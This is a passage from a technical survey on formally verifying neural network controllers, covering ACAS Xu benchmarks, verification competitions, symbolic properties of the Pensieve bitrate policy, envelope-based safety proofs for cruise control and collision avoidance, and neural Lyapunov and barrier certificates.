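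Of the 171 checks, 130 proved the property, 36 found a counterexample and 5 timed out. Katz and colleagues concluded that the 35 failures of property 2 were harmless and that the property itself was wrong. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn when the intruder is far away. The failure of property 8 was a real fault, in which a network's output differed from the table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already shown the problem, as they had with the "Do Not Climb" fault in ACAS X, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

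Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input could change the advice. For each of five inputs, they checked every point within δ of it in each coordinate. The time depended heavily on δ. At the slowest input, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

Checking this kind of robustness around every input at once requires two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the changed input. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and the inputs are no longer restricted to a small box. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could do this check only for small networks.

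### The ACAS Xu networks as a benchmark

The ACAS Xu networks have since become a standard test for verifiers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe 186 ACAS Xu problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks, and the other six apply to one network each. The organisers gave each tool 116 seconds per problem. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours per proof of property 1, and some of the original runs lasted days or never finished.

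The tool α,β-CROWN won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition in 2025, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it won again in 2026. It bounds the network's outputs with linear functions and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. The rankings combine scores from more than twenty benchmarks, so they don't show how many ACAS Xu problems the winner solved. The ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, are now among the smaller networks in the competition, where the largest has 138 million.

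Some of the old problems have probably become too easy. The Relusplitter benchmark was proposed on the grounds that many existing problems no longer distinguish between good tools because they are too easy or too hard. It rewrites ACAS Xu and other networks so that each computes the same function but bounds alone fix fewer of its ReLUs as active or inactive. The 2026 competition also added two ACAS Xu benchmarks of 50 problems each, one of them on monotonicity. A newer version of the competition's file format allows properties that compare several runs of a network.

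Verifiers can contain mistakes, so the scoring penalizes wrong answers heavily. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Two benchmarks specifically test for errors. One encodes 100 logic puzzles with known answers as networks, using constructions like those in the NP-completeness proof. In the other, every problem has a well-hidden counterexample, so any claimed proof indicates a bug in the verifier.

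Vibecheck came second in 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created the verifier over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. SobolBox, which bases its results on samples and an optimiser, came last of seven in 2025 and twelfth of thirteen in 2026. Its developer describes its claims that a property holds as "high-confidence but unsound".

### Pensieve and the trouble with chosen points

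The 2025 competition also included networks that choose the quality of streaming video. Pensieve, a well-known policy for this task, was trained by reinforcement learning. A video player downloads a film in segments of about four seconds and stores them in a buffer. For each segment, Pensieve picks one of six bitrates between 300 and 4,300 kilobits per second. If the bitrate is too high for the connection, the buffer runs empty and the video stops.

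Pensieve has 25 inputs, including the buffer level, the last bitrate, and the throughput and download time of each of the last eight segments. The network scores each bitrate and picks the one with the highest score.

Earlier work, such as WhiRL, checked Pensieve around particular points. WhiRL uses Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and one of the properties it checks is that Pensieve shouldn't pick the highest bitrate when the buffer holds at most one segment and recent throughput equals a given low value. Someone has to choose each point and decide what the policy should do there, which is difficult in reinforcement learning because no list of correct actions exists.

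Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, instead compare the policy's choices for pairs of similar inputs, without specifying which choice is right. They write π(x) for the action that the policy picks in state x. Their properties have the form

for every state x in the region and every permitted change s: f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d,

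where f measures the change in the action and d is the tolerance. They check three such properties of Pensieve:

- Capacity utilisation: when measured throughput rises, the bitrate doesn't fall sharply.
- Rebuffering avoidance: when the buffer is fuller, the bitrate isn't much lower.
- Robustness: small changes in any of the inputs don't change the bitrate sharply in either direction.

Each input may change by at most 0.01 on the network's scale. The paper's text defines a violation as a jump of more than three bitrate levels, but its list of queries also includes jumps of exactly three, so those evidently count too.

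### Two copies and six questions

As in the global robustness test by Katz and colleagues, the encoding uses two copies of the network, one with input x and the other with input x + s. The remaining difficulty is that "the bitrate with the highest score" isn't a linear function of the outputs. Zangooei and colleagues solve this by asking a separate question for each forbidden pair of choices. One of the questions for capacity utilisation is:

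is there a state x and a permitted rise s in throughput for which the first copy picks 4,300 and the second picks 1,200?

Once the chosen bitrate in each copy is fixed, the question needs only ten linear inequalities on the outputs, which ordinary verifiers can handle. Five require 4,300 to have the highest score in the first copy, and five require 1,200 to have the highest score in the second.

The first and second bitrates can each be any of the six levels, but only six pairs involve a fall of three levels or more. Robustness also forbids rises of that size, which makes twelve pairs. The property is false exactly when at least one of these pairs is possible, so checking each pair separately gives the same result as checking the whole property at once.

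The property allows the bitrate to drop two levels, for example from 4,300 to 1,850, when throughput rises by 0.01, so a proof of all six questions doesn't show that the bitrate never falls when throughput rises. The property also doesn't limit how far the bitrate could fall after a larger rise, since several permitted drops could follow one another.

### Verdicts and times

Zangooei and colleagues checked two versions of Pensieve, with 103,174 and 27,142 parameters, at six stages of training. They used α,β-CROWN and Gurobi, the latter with each ReLU's on/off state encoded as a variable that must be 0 or 1. Marabou doesn't support the way Pensieve divides its inputs. Individual queries took from around a second to the full time limit of ten minutes, so the six queries of a monotonicity property could take up to an hour on each tool.

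The tools settled most queries when each input stayed within the middle 60% to 80% of its range, and most of the answers for rebuffering avoidance and robustness were "safe". Many more queries timed out with the full ranges. For example, at one stage of training, the twelve robustness queries over the full ranges gave 4 safe results, 6 unknown and 2 unsafe, and the unsafe results are enough to show that the property is false.

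The coverage is smaller than these percentages suggest. The study assumes that all six bitrates are available, which fixes 6 of the 25 inputs. If the other 19 all vary, the middle 80% of every range contains 0.8¹⁹, or about 1.4%, of the full region's volume. The middle 60% contains about 0.006%. The excluded states include the emptiest buffers and the slowest connections, where a bad choice is most likely to interrupt the video.

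The smaller network earned nearly the same reward as the larger one throughout training but produced about 45% fewer unknown results, so a designer who wants a verifiable policy should try a smaller network first. Using both tools also helped. On about 60% of the resolved queries for the larger network, one tool reached an answer while the other timed out. α,β-CROWN normally uses a graphics card to speed up its calculations, but Zangooei and colleagues describe a computer with an ordinary processor and don't mention a graphics card, so the comparison may understate what that tool can do.

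Training generally reduced the number of violations of capacity utilisation in the larger network, but some queries that were safe at one stage became unsafe later. Each proof applies to one set of weights, so an operator who retrains the policy has to verify it again.

### How much more this covers than point checks

Zangooei and colleagues illustrate the difference with two inputs, one ranging from 0.3 to 1.5 and the other from 1.0 to 3.5. A point check lets each input change by up to 0.1 in either direction, so it covers a square 0.2 wide. Covering the whole region would take 6 × 13 = 78 such squares. With 19 inputs, each with a range five boxes wide, it would take 5¹⁹ boxes, or about 19 trillion.

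Point checks of this kind also require the action to stay the same. Any sensible policy changes its action somewhere, so these checks fail near every boundary between two actions, even where the change is harmless. Comparing two copies allows small changes everywhere and reports only large jumps.

These are good reasons to prefer symbolic properties, but the study doesn't run point checks on the same networks, so it doesn't measure how many of the violations would have been missed by checks at points chosen by an expert.

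The best evidence that symbolic checks find serious faults comes from another policy in the study, CMARS, which divides radio capacity between groups of mobile users. In a version that can assign up to 30 units, changing the inputs by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the allocation from 3 units to 29 under light traffic, when there was no need for extra capacity. When checking this policy's robustness, Gurobi proved 208 of the 210 forbidden pairs impossible and found that the other two could occur. Testing only typical traffic could easily have missed those two.

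Aurora controls how fast a computer sends data over a network, and its verification results depended on the input ranges checked. All three tools proved all three of its properties when each input stayed in the middle 70% of its range. Over the full ranges, Marabou and α,β-CROWN timed out, while Gurobi found a violation of every property. Aurora has nine inputs, so the proofs cover only about 4% of the full input volume. Zangooei and colleagues checked a version retrained with ReLUs because many verifiers can't handle the original's tanh activation, so their results don't carry over to the original network.

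### Real numbers and rounded numbers

All these proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 equals 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 equals 1. The same network can therefore produce slightly different outputs on different hardware or software, and a proof over the real numbers doesn't cover these differences.

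Rounding differences are usually tiny, so they matter mainly when a property holds by a small margin. In the two-ReLU example, the command never exceeds 1, so rounding won't take it past a limit of 1.2 but might take it past a limit of exactly 1. A policy that picks the action with the highest score is vulnerable wherever two scores are almost equal, since rounding could change which action it picks. One remedy is to prove that the forbidden action's score is below the highest score by some margin, and separately that the rounding error is smaller than that margin.

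The verifier's own calculations raise a similar problem, because Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic. Exact fractions would make it at least ten times slower. Reluplex measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but don't guarantee soundness.

The competition organisers used to accept counterexamples that satisfied the constraints only within a small tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be right, as with δ-complete procedures. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample must satisfy the constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraints by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample against tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues note that borderline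 cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

Some verifiers partly solve this by writing out a proof certificate, as the active corner software does. A much simpler program then checks the certificate with exact arithmetic. Katz and colleagues listed such certificates as future work in 2017, and Marabou can now produce them for ReLU networks. A certificate guards against both rounding errors and bugs in the verifier, which is especially useful when an AI system wrote the code. But the proof assumes the network computes with real numbers, so it doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network. Some tools address rounding directly, such as PyRAT, which came third in both years and is designed to keep its bounds valid under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

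### Good advice at every step can still lead to a collision

Even with perfect arithmetic, an open-loop property doesn't guarantee the closed loop is safe. Properties 3 and 4 of ACAS Xu require the networks to advise a turn when the intruder is directly ahead. Suppose the networks always alternated between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn. Both properties would hold, but the aircraft would weave a few degrees from side to side and keep flying towards the intruder.

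Zangooei and colleagues reply that their properties cover every state in the region, so they hold however the system reached that state. A sudden jump in the bitrate therefore can't occur anywhere in the region, even after an unusual history. But the properties don't limit what a long series of acceptable choices can lead to. Zangooei and colleagues also point out that a useless policy that always picks the same bitrate would satisfy all three Pensieve properties. They therefore recommend these checks for policies that already perform well in training.

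A proof of collision avoidance has to connect the network's advice to the motion of the aircraft. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with the safe regions from the ACAS X proof to verify that following the networks' advice prevents collisions.

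## VerSAILLE: carrying a symbolic proof over to a neural controller

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) turned the suggestion by Katz and colleagues into a general method called VerSAILLE. It starts from a control envelope, which specifies the actions proved safe in each state. The ACAS X proof contains one, since it lets the system switch to any advisory whose safe region contains the current situation. If a network only picks actions from the envelope, the envelope's safety proof also covers the network, for an unlimited time. The verifier therefore only has to check single decisions, without following the network and the plant together through time.

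### From envelope to query

The running example in the paper is adaptive cruise control. A car follows another that drives at a constant speed. The gap between them is p, and the following car closes it at speed w, which is negative when the car is falling back. The controller picks a braking rate a between −A (full acceleration) and B (full braking), and picks again at least every T seconds. (The paper's formulas are inconsistent about signs. The ones below count braking as positive.)

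The envelope always permits full braking. It permits a weaker rate a only if full braking would still prevent a collision T seconds later. By then the gap will be p − Tw + aT²/2 and the closing speed w − Ta, so the main condition is

(w − Ta)² < 2B(p − Tw + aT²/2).

If the car stops closing in before the T seconds are up, the gap is smallest at that moment, and an extra condition keeps it positive then.

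The proof rests on an invariant, a property that is true at the start and that every permitted decision preserves:

p > 0 and w² ≤ 2Bp.

When the car is closing in, this means the gap is at least the distance full braking needs. From any such state, a permitted action followed by up to T seconds of motion leads to another such state, so the car never reaches p = 0. Teuber and colleagues proved this in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover used for ACAS X.

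A technique called ModelPlex then derives from the envelope a formula that relates the current state to the chosen action and is true only if the envelope permits that action. This gives the query for the network verifier:

is there a state that satisfies the invariant in which the network's action violates the derived formula?

If the verifier proves that there is none, the network-controlled car is safe for as long as it drives. To make this rigorous, Teuber and colleagues describe the network as a program in differential dynamic logic and show that the envelope allows everything this program does.

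For example, suppose B = 5 m/s², T = 0.5 s, the gap is 45 m and the car is closing at 20 m/s. Full braking needs 40 m, so the state satisfies the invariant. If the car doesn't brake for half a second, the gap shrinks to 35 m, but the car still needs 40 m. The formula gives a minimum braking rate of about 2.4 m/s², so a network that outputs 3 m/s² passes and one that outputs 2 m/s² fails.

### Where the symbols become numbers

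The proof covers every parameter value until the network comes in.

| Step | Symbols | Ranges | Fixed numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the envelope and invariant | A, B, T, gap, closing speed, action | none | none |
| Derived formula | the same | none | none |
| Query about the network | none | gap from 0 to 100, closing speed from −200 to 200 | A = B = 100, T = 0.1, all weights |

The final guarantee therefore holds for one braking power and every reaction time up to a fixed maximum. An engineer who changes the brakes or retrains the network has to run a new query, but can reuse the proof of the envelope. The paper gives no units for these numbers. In metres and seconds, braking at 100 would be about ten times gravitational acceleration, so the network is a test case and not a design for a real car.

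The ranges also limit the "unlimited time" guarantee, because the theorem covers only runs that stay inside them. If the car falls more than 100 behind, nothing constrains what the network does there, and the car could return too fast to brake in time.

### How Mosaic answers the query

Ordinary network verifiers accept queries made of linear inequalities, with one region of inputs and a list of forbidden output regions. The cruise control query doesn't have this form. It contains w², a² and the product of a and w, because stopping distances grow with the square of the speed. Its logical structure is also complicated. The formula permits an action if any one of several sets of conditions holds, so an action violates it only if every set fails, and each set can fail in more than one way.

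Teuber and colleagues wrote a second procedure, Mosaic, to translate such queries for existing verifiers. It works in four steps.

1. It adds linear approximations to each nonlinear inequality. For example, with B = 100 the invariant requires p ≥ w²/200. For closing speeds from 0 to 50, a gap of at least 12.5 is certain to be enough, and for speeds from 50 to 100, a gap of at least 50 is. A gap of 12 at a closing speed of 40 is also enough, since the car needs only 8, but this approximation can't show it. Mosaic keeps the original inequality alongside the approximation for such cases.
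2. It cuts the input space into tiles that don't overlap, and collects for each tile all the outputs that would be unsafe there. The verifier then has to work out only once what the network can output on that tile. Splitting the query into every separate combination of inequalities would repeat this work many times.
3. It sends each tile to an ordinary verifier, nnenum, without the nonlinear inequalities. The verifier returns every region in which the network might violate the query. Within each region, every ReLU stays either on or off, so the network is a single linear function.
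4. It replaces the network with that linear function and checks the original nonlinear inequalities exactly, using the solver Z3. If they have a solution, the counterexample is real. Otherwise, the approximation caused a false alarm, and Mosaic discards the region.

The last step makes exact reasoning tractable because the substitution leaves only the network's inputs as variables. Cruise control has two inputs, however many ReLUs the network contains. Encoding the whole network as a polynomial problem would add at least one variable for every ReLU.

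Teuber and colleagues prove that Mosaic is sound and complete. Completeness requires a network made of linear pieces, polynomial inequalities, bounded ranges for all inputs and outputs, and a complete linear verifier. The theory behind VerSAILLE also covers sigmoid and tanh networks, but Mosaic doesn't, and its implementation, N³V, handles only ReLUs. The theorem doesn't bound the running time, which in the worst case doubles with each additional ReLU.

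Mosaic is complete in the sense that, given enough time, it always determines whether the network stays in the envelope. It is not complete for the car's safety, because a network that leaves the envelope may still never cause a crash.

### Cruise control results

Teuber and colleagues trained two cruise control networks, one with two layers of 64 ReLUs and the other with four such layers. Analysing either network took between 47 seconds and five minutes, depending on how fine the approximation was. A finer approximation sometimes slowed the analysis because it produces more tiles.

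The larger network chose unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes in simulation. Teuber and colleagues retrained it twice, starting about 13% of the training runs inside the regions that Mosaic had found. The analysis then took 124 seconds and proved the network safe except when the gap is below 0.08 and the relative speed is low, where a backup controller would have to brake. One table in the paper lists the proof as covering 100% of the state space, although the proof excludes this small region.

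General-purpose solvers couldn't answer the same query. Three, including dReal, had no answer after 12 hours, two returned "unknown", and Mathematica ran out of memory. Teuber and colleagues also tried four tools that track a network and its plant over a limited period. On 0.009% of the states, only NNV proved anything. It took 711 seconds to prove that the car is safe for 0.1 seconds. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these tools, which don't need a hand-proved envelope and were built to answer a different question, but it shows how much work the envelope saves.

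### Vertical collision avoidance

The most demanding test used networks that other researchers had trained to give ACAS X's vertical advice. Each has six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs and chooses among nine advisories. Teuber and colleagues reused the envelope and invariant from the proof by Jeannin and colleagues. The resulting queries had up to 112 distinct inequalities. For one network, up to 39 trillion combinations of these inequalities were logically possible, and Mosaic reduced them to about 19,000 linear queries.

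The analysis covered every intruder in level flight within 8,000 ft vertically and between 6 and 40 seconds away, with the pilot's own aircraft climbing or descending at up to 100 ft/s. Like the analysis by Jeannin and colleagues, it left out the "Clear of Conflict" advisory.

| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Regions with counterexamples | First one found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Climb | safe | 0.35 h | none | – |
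| Do Not Descend | safe | 0.28 h | none | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 2 min |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 5 min |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 58 min |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 22 min |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 83 min |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 32 min |

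In one counterexample, the pilot is following advice to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. The network then advises a descent at the same rate, and a near-collision occurs six seconds later.

The proof for "Do Not Climb" needed the exact check in Mosaic's last step, because the linear approximation alone had raised false alarms. The two proofs establish that any advisory these networks give, other than "Clear of Conflict", is safe for the pilot to keep following against a level intruder. When Teuber and colleagues looked at intruders that climb or descend, without trying to cover every case, they found counterexamples for these two networks as well. The proofs also don't establish that the eight networks together are safe. The previous advisory determines which network gives the next one, so an encounter that starts with a safe network can pass to an unsafe one.

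### What a region adds to a failing test

A failing test identifies one bad input but doesn't show how far the fault extends. A counterexample region comes with its straight boundaries and the linear function the network computes inside it, so the engineer can see how large the fault is and what the network does throughout the region.

A complete list of the regions where a controller fails also proves that it doesn't fail anywhere else. Teuber and colleagues could therefore say exactly where the retrained cruise controller needs a backup. An engineer with only failing tests could add a backup around each one, but wouldn't know whether other failures remained. The regions can also serve as starting points for retraining, as they did for the cruise controller.

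The number of regions is a poor measure of danger because it depends on how the ReLUs divide the input space, which may split one large fault into thousands of regions. Enumeration is also slow. The first counterexample after "Descend at 1,500 ft/min" took about two minutes to find, and the full list took over five hours. An engineer who would discard any faulty network can stop at the first counterexample.

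A third case study, on steering an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, shows what tests can miss. The trained network flew 30,000 time steps without a crash, but a 4.1-hour analysis found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space and confirmed real counterexamples in 72 regions. Some of the unconfirmed regions may be false alarms, because Teuber and colleagues limited each exact check to four seconds. The network failed only under particular sequences of gusts, which the simulator's random wind almost never produced.

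### How often does leaving the envelope matter?

In the cruise control example, leaving the envelope is usually serious. Suppose the car with the 45 m gap brakes at 2 m/s² instead of 2.4. Half a second later, it is 35.25 m behind the other car and closing at 19 m/s. It then needs 36.1 m to avoid a collision, so it will hit the other car unless that car speeds up. The controller can correct the mistake only if it makes its next decision early enough.

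The aircraft envelope is less exact because it judges each piece of advice as if the aircraft would follow it forever, a standard the ACAS X designers had rejected. Some of the regions in the table may therefore be cases that later advice would correct. Teuber and colleagues show several encounters that end in a near-collision, but don't estimate what share of the regions contain one.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) provides better evidence. It extends the method to a highway on which the car in front may brake or accelerate at any time. The following car's reaction time and braking power may also vary during the drive, within symbolic limits. The invariant now compares the points where the two cars would stop. If both cars travel at 30 m/s, the follower can count on braking at 5 m/s² and the leader may brake at 8 m/s², the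 follower needs 90 m to stop and the leader only 56.25 m. The follower must therefore keep a bumper-to-bumper gap of more than 33.75 m.

Prebet and colleagues trained two networks to choose between braking, coasting and accelerating, and neither stayed in the envelope. The team then ran simulations starting from representative points of the counterexample regions, once with ordinary traffic and once with the front car making an emergency stop.

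| Network | Analysis time | Counterexample regions | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Crashes, front car brakes hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 h | 14,917 | 538 | 3,593 |
| Second, retrained on more emergency stops | 1.9 h | 11,059 | 4,852 | 8,713 |

Assuming each region supplied one run, the first network crashed in about 4% of cases in ordinary traffic and 24% with hard braking. The second crashed in 44% and 79%. Many departures from the envelope therefore did no harm in simulation, but too many caused crashes for an engineer to dismiss them as technicalities. A few of the second network's crashes came from the simulator's coarse time steps, since in 221 cases even an emergency stop appeared to fail.

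The verifier found that the second network could fail from starting states unlike those used in testing. In the tests, the network drove 1,000 runs behind a hard-braking car without a crash. By the rule of three, this supports a crash rate below 0.3%, but only for starting states like the ones tested.

The derived formula is also useful for a network that fails verification. A monitor can evaluate the formula before every action and override the network when the action is outside the envelope. The first network crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 runs behind a hard-braking car when it ran by itself, and in none with a monitor. But unlike a network that passes verification, a monitored network needs a safe fallback action and a monitor running on the vehicle.

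### The model and the envelope

All these guarantees depend on the plant model, and Prebet and colleagues found a mismatch between the model and their case study's simulator before they had verified anything. In the simulator, the action labelled "brake" lowered a target speed by one step, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15. The written specification described direct braking, so a proof based on it did not apply to the networks supplied with the simulator, and they had to train new ones with a different setting. They treated the specification as correct, but acknowledge that in other projects the model could be wrong.

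A person also has to supply the envelope. Decades of control theory provide candidates for aircraft and cars, but for a new kind of plant, finding an envelope may be harder than training the network. Teuber and colleagues point to CESAR, a program that can construct some envelopes automatically. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) instead uses reachability software to compute an envelope together with an invariant that holds despite disturbances, and proves in differential dynamic logic that any envelope of this kind is safe for all time. This reduces the manual work, but reachability software generally calculates with numerical ranges, so an envelope found this way probably won't have the symbolic parameters of a hand-made one.

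The same division of labour also works outside vehicles and with other software. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, apply it to a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, too much of which damages the kidneys. They use the proof assistant Rocq for the argument about unlimited time and the verifier Marabou for the network. In their model, the concentration that a dose adds to the blood rises to a peak and then decays, and the peak is proportional to the dose. If the current concentration is c, the network's dose is f(c) and the limit is C, the condition on a single decision is

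c + K · f(c) ≤ C,

where K depends on how fast the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug and on the volume in which it spreads. As long as doses are far enough apart for each to peak before the next, meeting this condition every time keeps the concentration below the limit forever.

This condition is linear in the network's input and output, so it doesn't need Mosaic. The patient's characteristics stay symbolic in the Rocq proof and become numbers when Sirman and colleagues query the network, just as braking power did for the car. The verifier can't represent the exponentials in K exactly, so the researchers replace them with slightly higher or lower numbers, always erring on the safe side.

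The plant model is again the weak point. It describes a dose that the body absorbs gradually, like a swallowed one, but hospitals treat severe infections by infusing vancomycin into a vein. Infusion generally produces a higher peak from the same dose, so K would have to be larger.

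## Neural stability and safety certificates: proving inequalities over a region

When nobody can write down the kind of invariant VerSAILLE needs, an engineer can train a second neural network to take its place, and then prove that this network has the required properties. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) divides such a proof into a proof rule, which is a list of inequalities that together imply the desired behaviour, and a certificate, which is a function that satisfies them. The rule comes from a theorem, so training only has to find the certificate.

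### From all future time to one inequality

A barrier function h proves safety. It must be negative at every unsafe state, and wherever h(x) ≥ 0 the motion must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x), for some constant α > 0.

So h may fall, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If it starts at h₀ ≥ 0, it is at least h₀e^(−αt) after t seconds, so it never becomes negative and the system never reaches an unsafe state. By the chain rule, dh/dt equals ∇h(x) · f(x), where f(x) is the velocity of the closed loop at state x. Both sides of the inequality depend only on the current state, so checking it doesn't require simulating the motion.

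The cruise control invariant has this form, with h = 2Bp − w², where p is the gap, w the closing speed and B the full braking rate. Under full braking, p changes at the rate −w and w at the rate −B, so dh/dt = −2Bw + 2wB = 0, which is at least −αh whenever h ≥ 0.

A Lyapunov function V proves stability, which means that the system settles at a target state (the equilibrium), such as a drone hovering in place. V is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and shrinks as the system moves. For a system that jumps from x to g(x) at each step, the condition is

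V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), for some κ between 0 and 1.

After n steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ⁿ times its starting value, so the state converges to the equilibrium. In continuous time, the condition becomes ∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ −κV(x). The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges. A set of the form V(x) < ρ lies inside that region if the inequality holds throughout the set and the state can't leave the area the proof covers.

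Some barrier proofs show only that each state has at least one permitted control that satisfies the inequality. The function in such a proof is called a control barrier function. It doesn't show that a particular policy picks a safe control, so engineers combine it with a filter that corrects the policy's action when necessary.

### Bounding a network with straight lines

The remaining step is to prove that F(x) ≥ 0 for every x in a box, where F combines the plant, the policy and the certificate. α,β-CROWN, which won the recent verification competitions, can do this. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to put control problems into a form it accepts.

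The verifier breaks F into simple operations and encloses each nonlinear one between two linear functions, which form its linear relaxation. Suppose the input z of a ReLU ranges from l to u, with l < 0 < u. The upper line joins (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line can be αz for any α from 0 to 1. For a smooth activation such as tanh, the choice of lines depends on where the input interval lies relative to the curve's inflection point.

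The verifier substitutes these lines backwards through the network from the output, using the lower or upper line according to the sign of each coefficient. The result is a linear function of x that is never above F in the box. A linear function reaches its minimum over a box at a corner, and this minimum takes almost no time to compute. If the minimum is at least zero, the inequality holds throughout the box.

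For example, let x be the number of degrees by which a room is warmer than its target, and suppose that a thermostat removes half of the error at each step, so g(x) = x/2. As a Lyapunov function, take V(x) = |x|, which a network can compute with two ReLUs as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). With κ = 0.1, the claim is that

F(x) = 0.9V(x) − V(x/2) ≥ 0 for all x from −2 to 2.

Over the whole range, each ReLU can be on or off. Taking α = 0 for the lower lines gives 0.9V(x) ≥ 0. For V(x/2), the upper lines are (x/2 + 1)/2 and (1 − x/2)/2, which add up to 1. The bound is therefore F(x) ≥ −1, which is inconclusive. Other values of α don't help, because every lower line equals 0 at x = 0, so the bound there is still −1.

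Now we split the range at 0. For x from 0 to 2, we know which ReLUs are on, so V(x) = x and V(x/2) = x/2. Then F(x) = 0.4x, which is never negative. On the other half, F(x) = −0.4x, which is also never negative. Checking these two boxes proves that the error shrinks by at least 10% at every step from any of the infinitely many starting temperatures.

Keeping x as a symbol also matters, because the two terms are then linear functions of x and can cancel. On the right half, 0.9V(x) is at least 0 and V(x/2) is at most 1, so bounding them separately would again give a lower bound of −1.

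Branch and bound repeats this process, splitting every box whose bound is inconclusive. α,β-CROWN can split a box across the side that loosens the bound most, and it processes tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics card. It usually tries a gradient attack first, starting from many states and moving each one in the direction that lowers F fastest. If the attack finds a violation, the inequality is false and branch and bound is unnecessary. If time runs out before every box is resolved, the result is "unknown".

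Continuous-time systems are harder because the condition contains the product ∇V(x) · f(x), and linear bounds on a product are loose. If a and b each range from −1 to 1, one valid lower bound is ab ≥ −a − b − 1, which gives −3 at a = b = 1, where the product is 1. Halving both ranges cuts the largest error to a quarter, but covering the original region then takes four boxes.

### Train, attack, retrain

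Most researchers who train certificates use a loop known as counterexample-guided synthesis:

1. Train the policy and certificate on a set of states, with a penalty wherever the inequality fails.
2. Search for other states where it fails, using a gradient attack or a solver.
3. Add those states to the training set and train again.
4. When the search finds no more failures, run the verifier.

The loop works well for repairing a certificate that is almost right, but badly from a poor start. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tried the loop without a preparatory stage on a cart that balances a pole and on a drone. None of the resulting controllers passed even a test on simulated trajectories.

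Their preparatory stage uses a theorem by Zubov, which describes a function W that is 0 at the equilibrium and rises to 1 exactly at the edge of the region of attraction. One such function is

W(x) = tanh(a ∫₀^∞ ‖φ(t, x)‖ᵖ dt),

where φ(t, x) is the state t seconds after starting from x, with the equilibrium at 0, and a and p are positive constants. The integral adds up the system's distance from the equilibrium over its whole future. If the system never settles, the integral is infinite and W is 1. A network trained to imitate W therefore learns where the edge is. Simulating the whole future would be slow, so Li and colleagues simulate a fraction of a second and use the network's own estimate for the rest.

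They also choose training states from both inside and outside the current estimate of the region. Random samples would almost all miss the region, which for the cart-pole fills less than 1% of the final training box. The box starts small and grows to contain the trajectories that converge. For an object pushed along a line (the double integrator), it grew from ±1 in both position and velocity to ±27.6 in position and ±9.6 in velocity.

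Another option is certified training. The bounds that α,β-CROWN computes are differentiable, so training can raise the proved lower bound directly instead of correcting one bad state at a time. Li and colleagues report in their tutorial that a model for a planar drone trained this way took a fifth as long to verify as one from the counterexample loop.

### Where the margin disappears

In the thermostat example, F is 0 at the equilibrium, and the proof succeeded only because the split fell exactly there. If the range were −2 to 3, repeated halving would always leave 0 inside one of the boxes, and the bound on that box would always be slightly negative. The verifier would keep halving forever, even though the claim is true. α,β-CROWN can also split by whether a ReLU is on or off, which would prove the claim in this example, but tanh has no kink to split at.

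A trained V usually has real violations near the equilibrium too. Li and colleagues use a network whose output is always positive, so V isn't exactly 0 at the equilibrium and may reach its minimum slightly away from that point.

The outer edge causes similar trouble. Zubov's function changes at the rate

dW/dt = −a(1 + W)(1 − W)‖x‖ᵖ.

This rate is zero at the equilibrium, where ‖x‖ = 0, and approaches zero at the edge, where W approaches 1. The factor (1 + W)(1 − W) is 0.75 at W = 0.5 but 0.02 at W = 0.99. Near the equilibrium or the edge, a small error in the trained network is enough to make V rise where it should fall.

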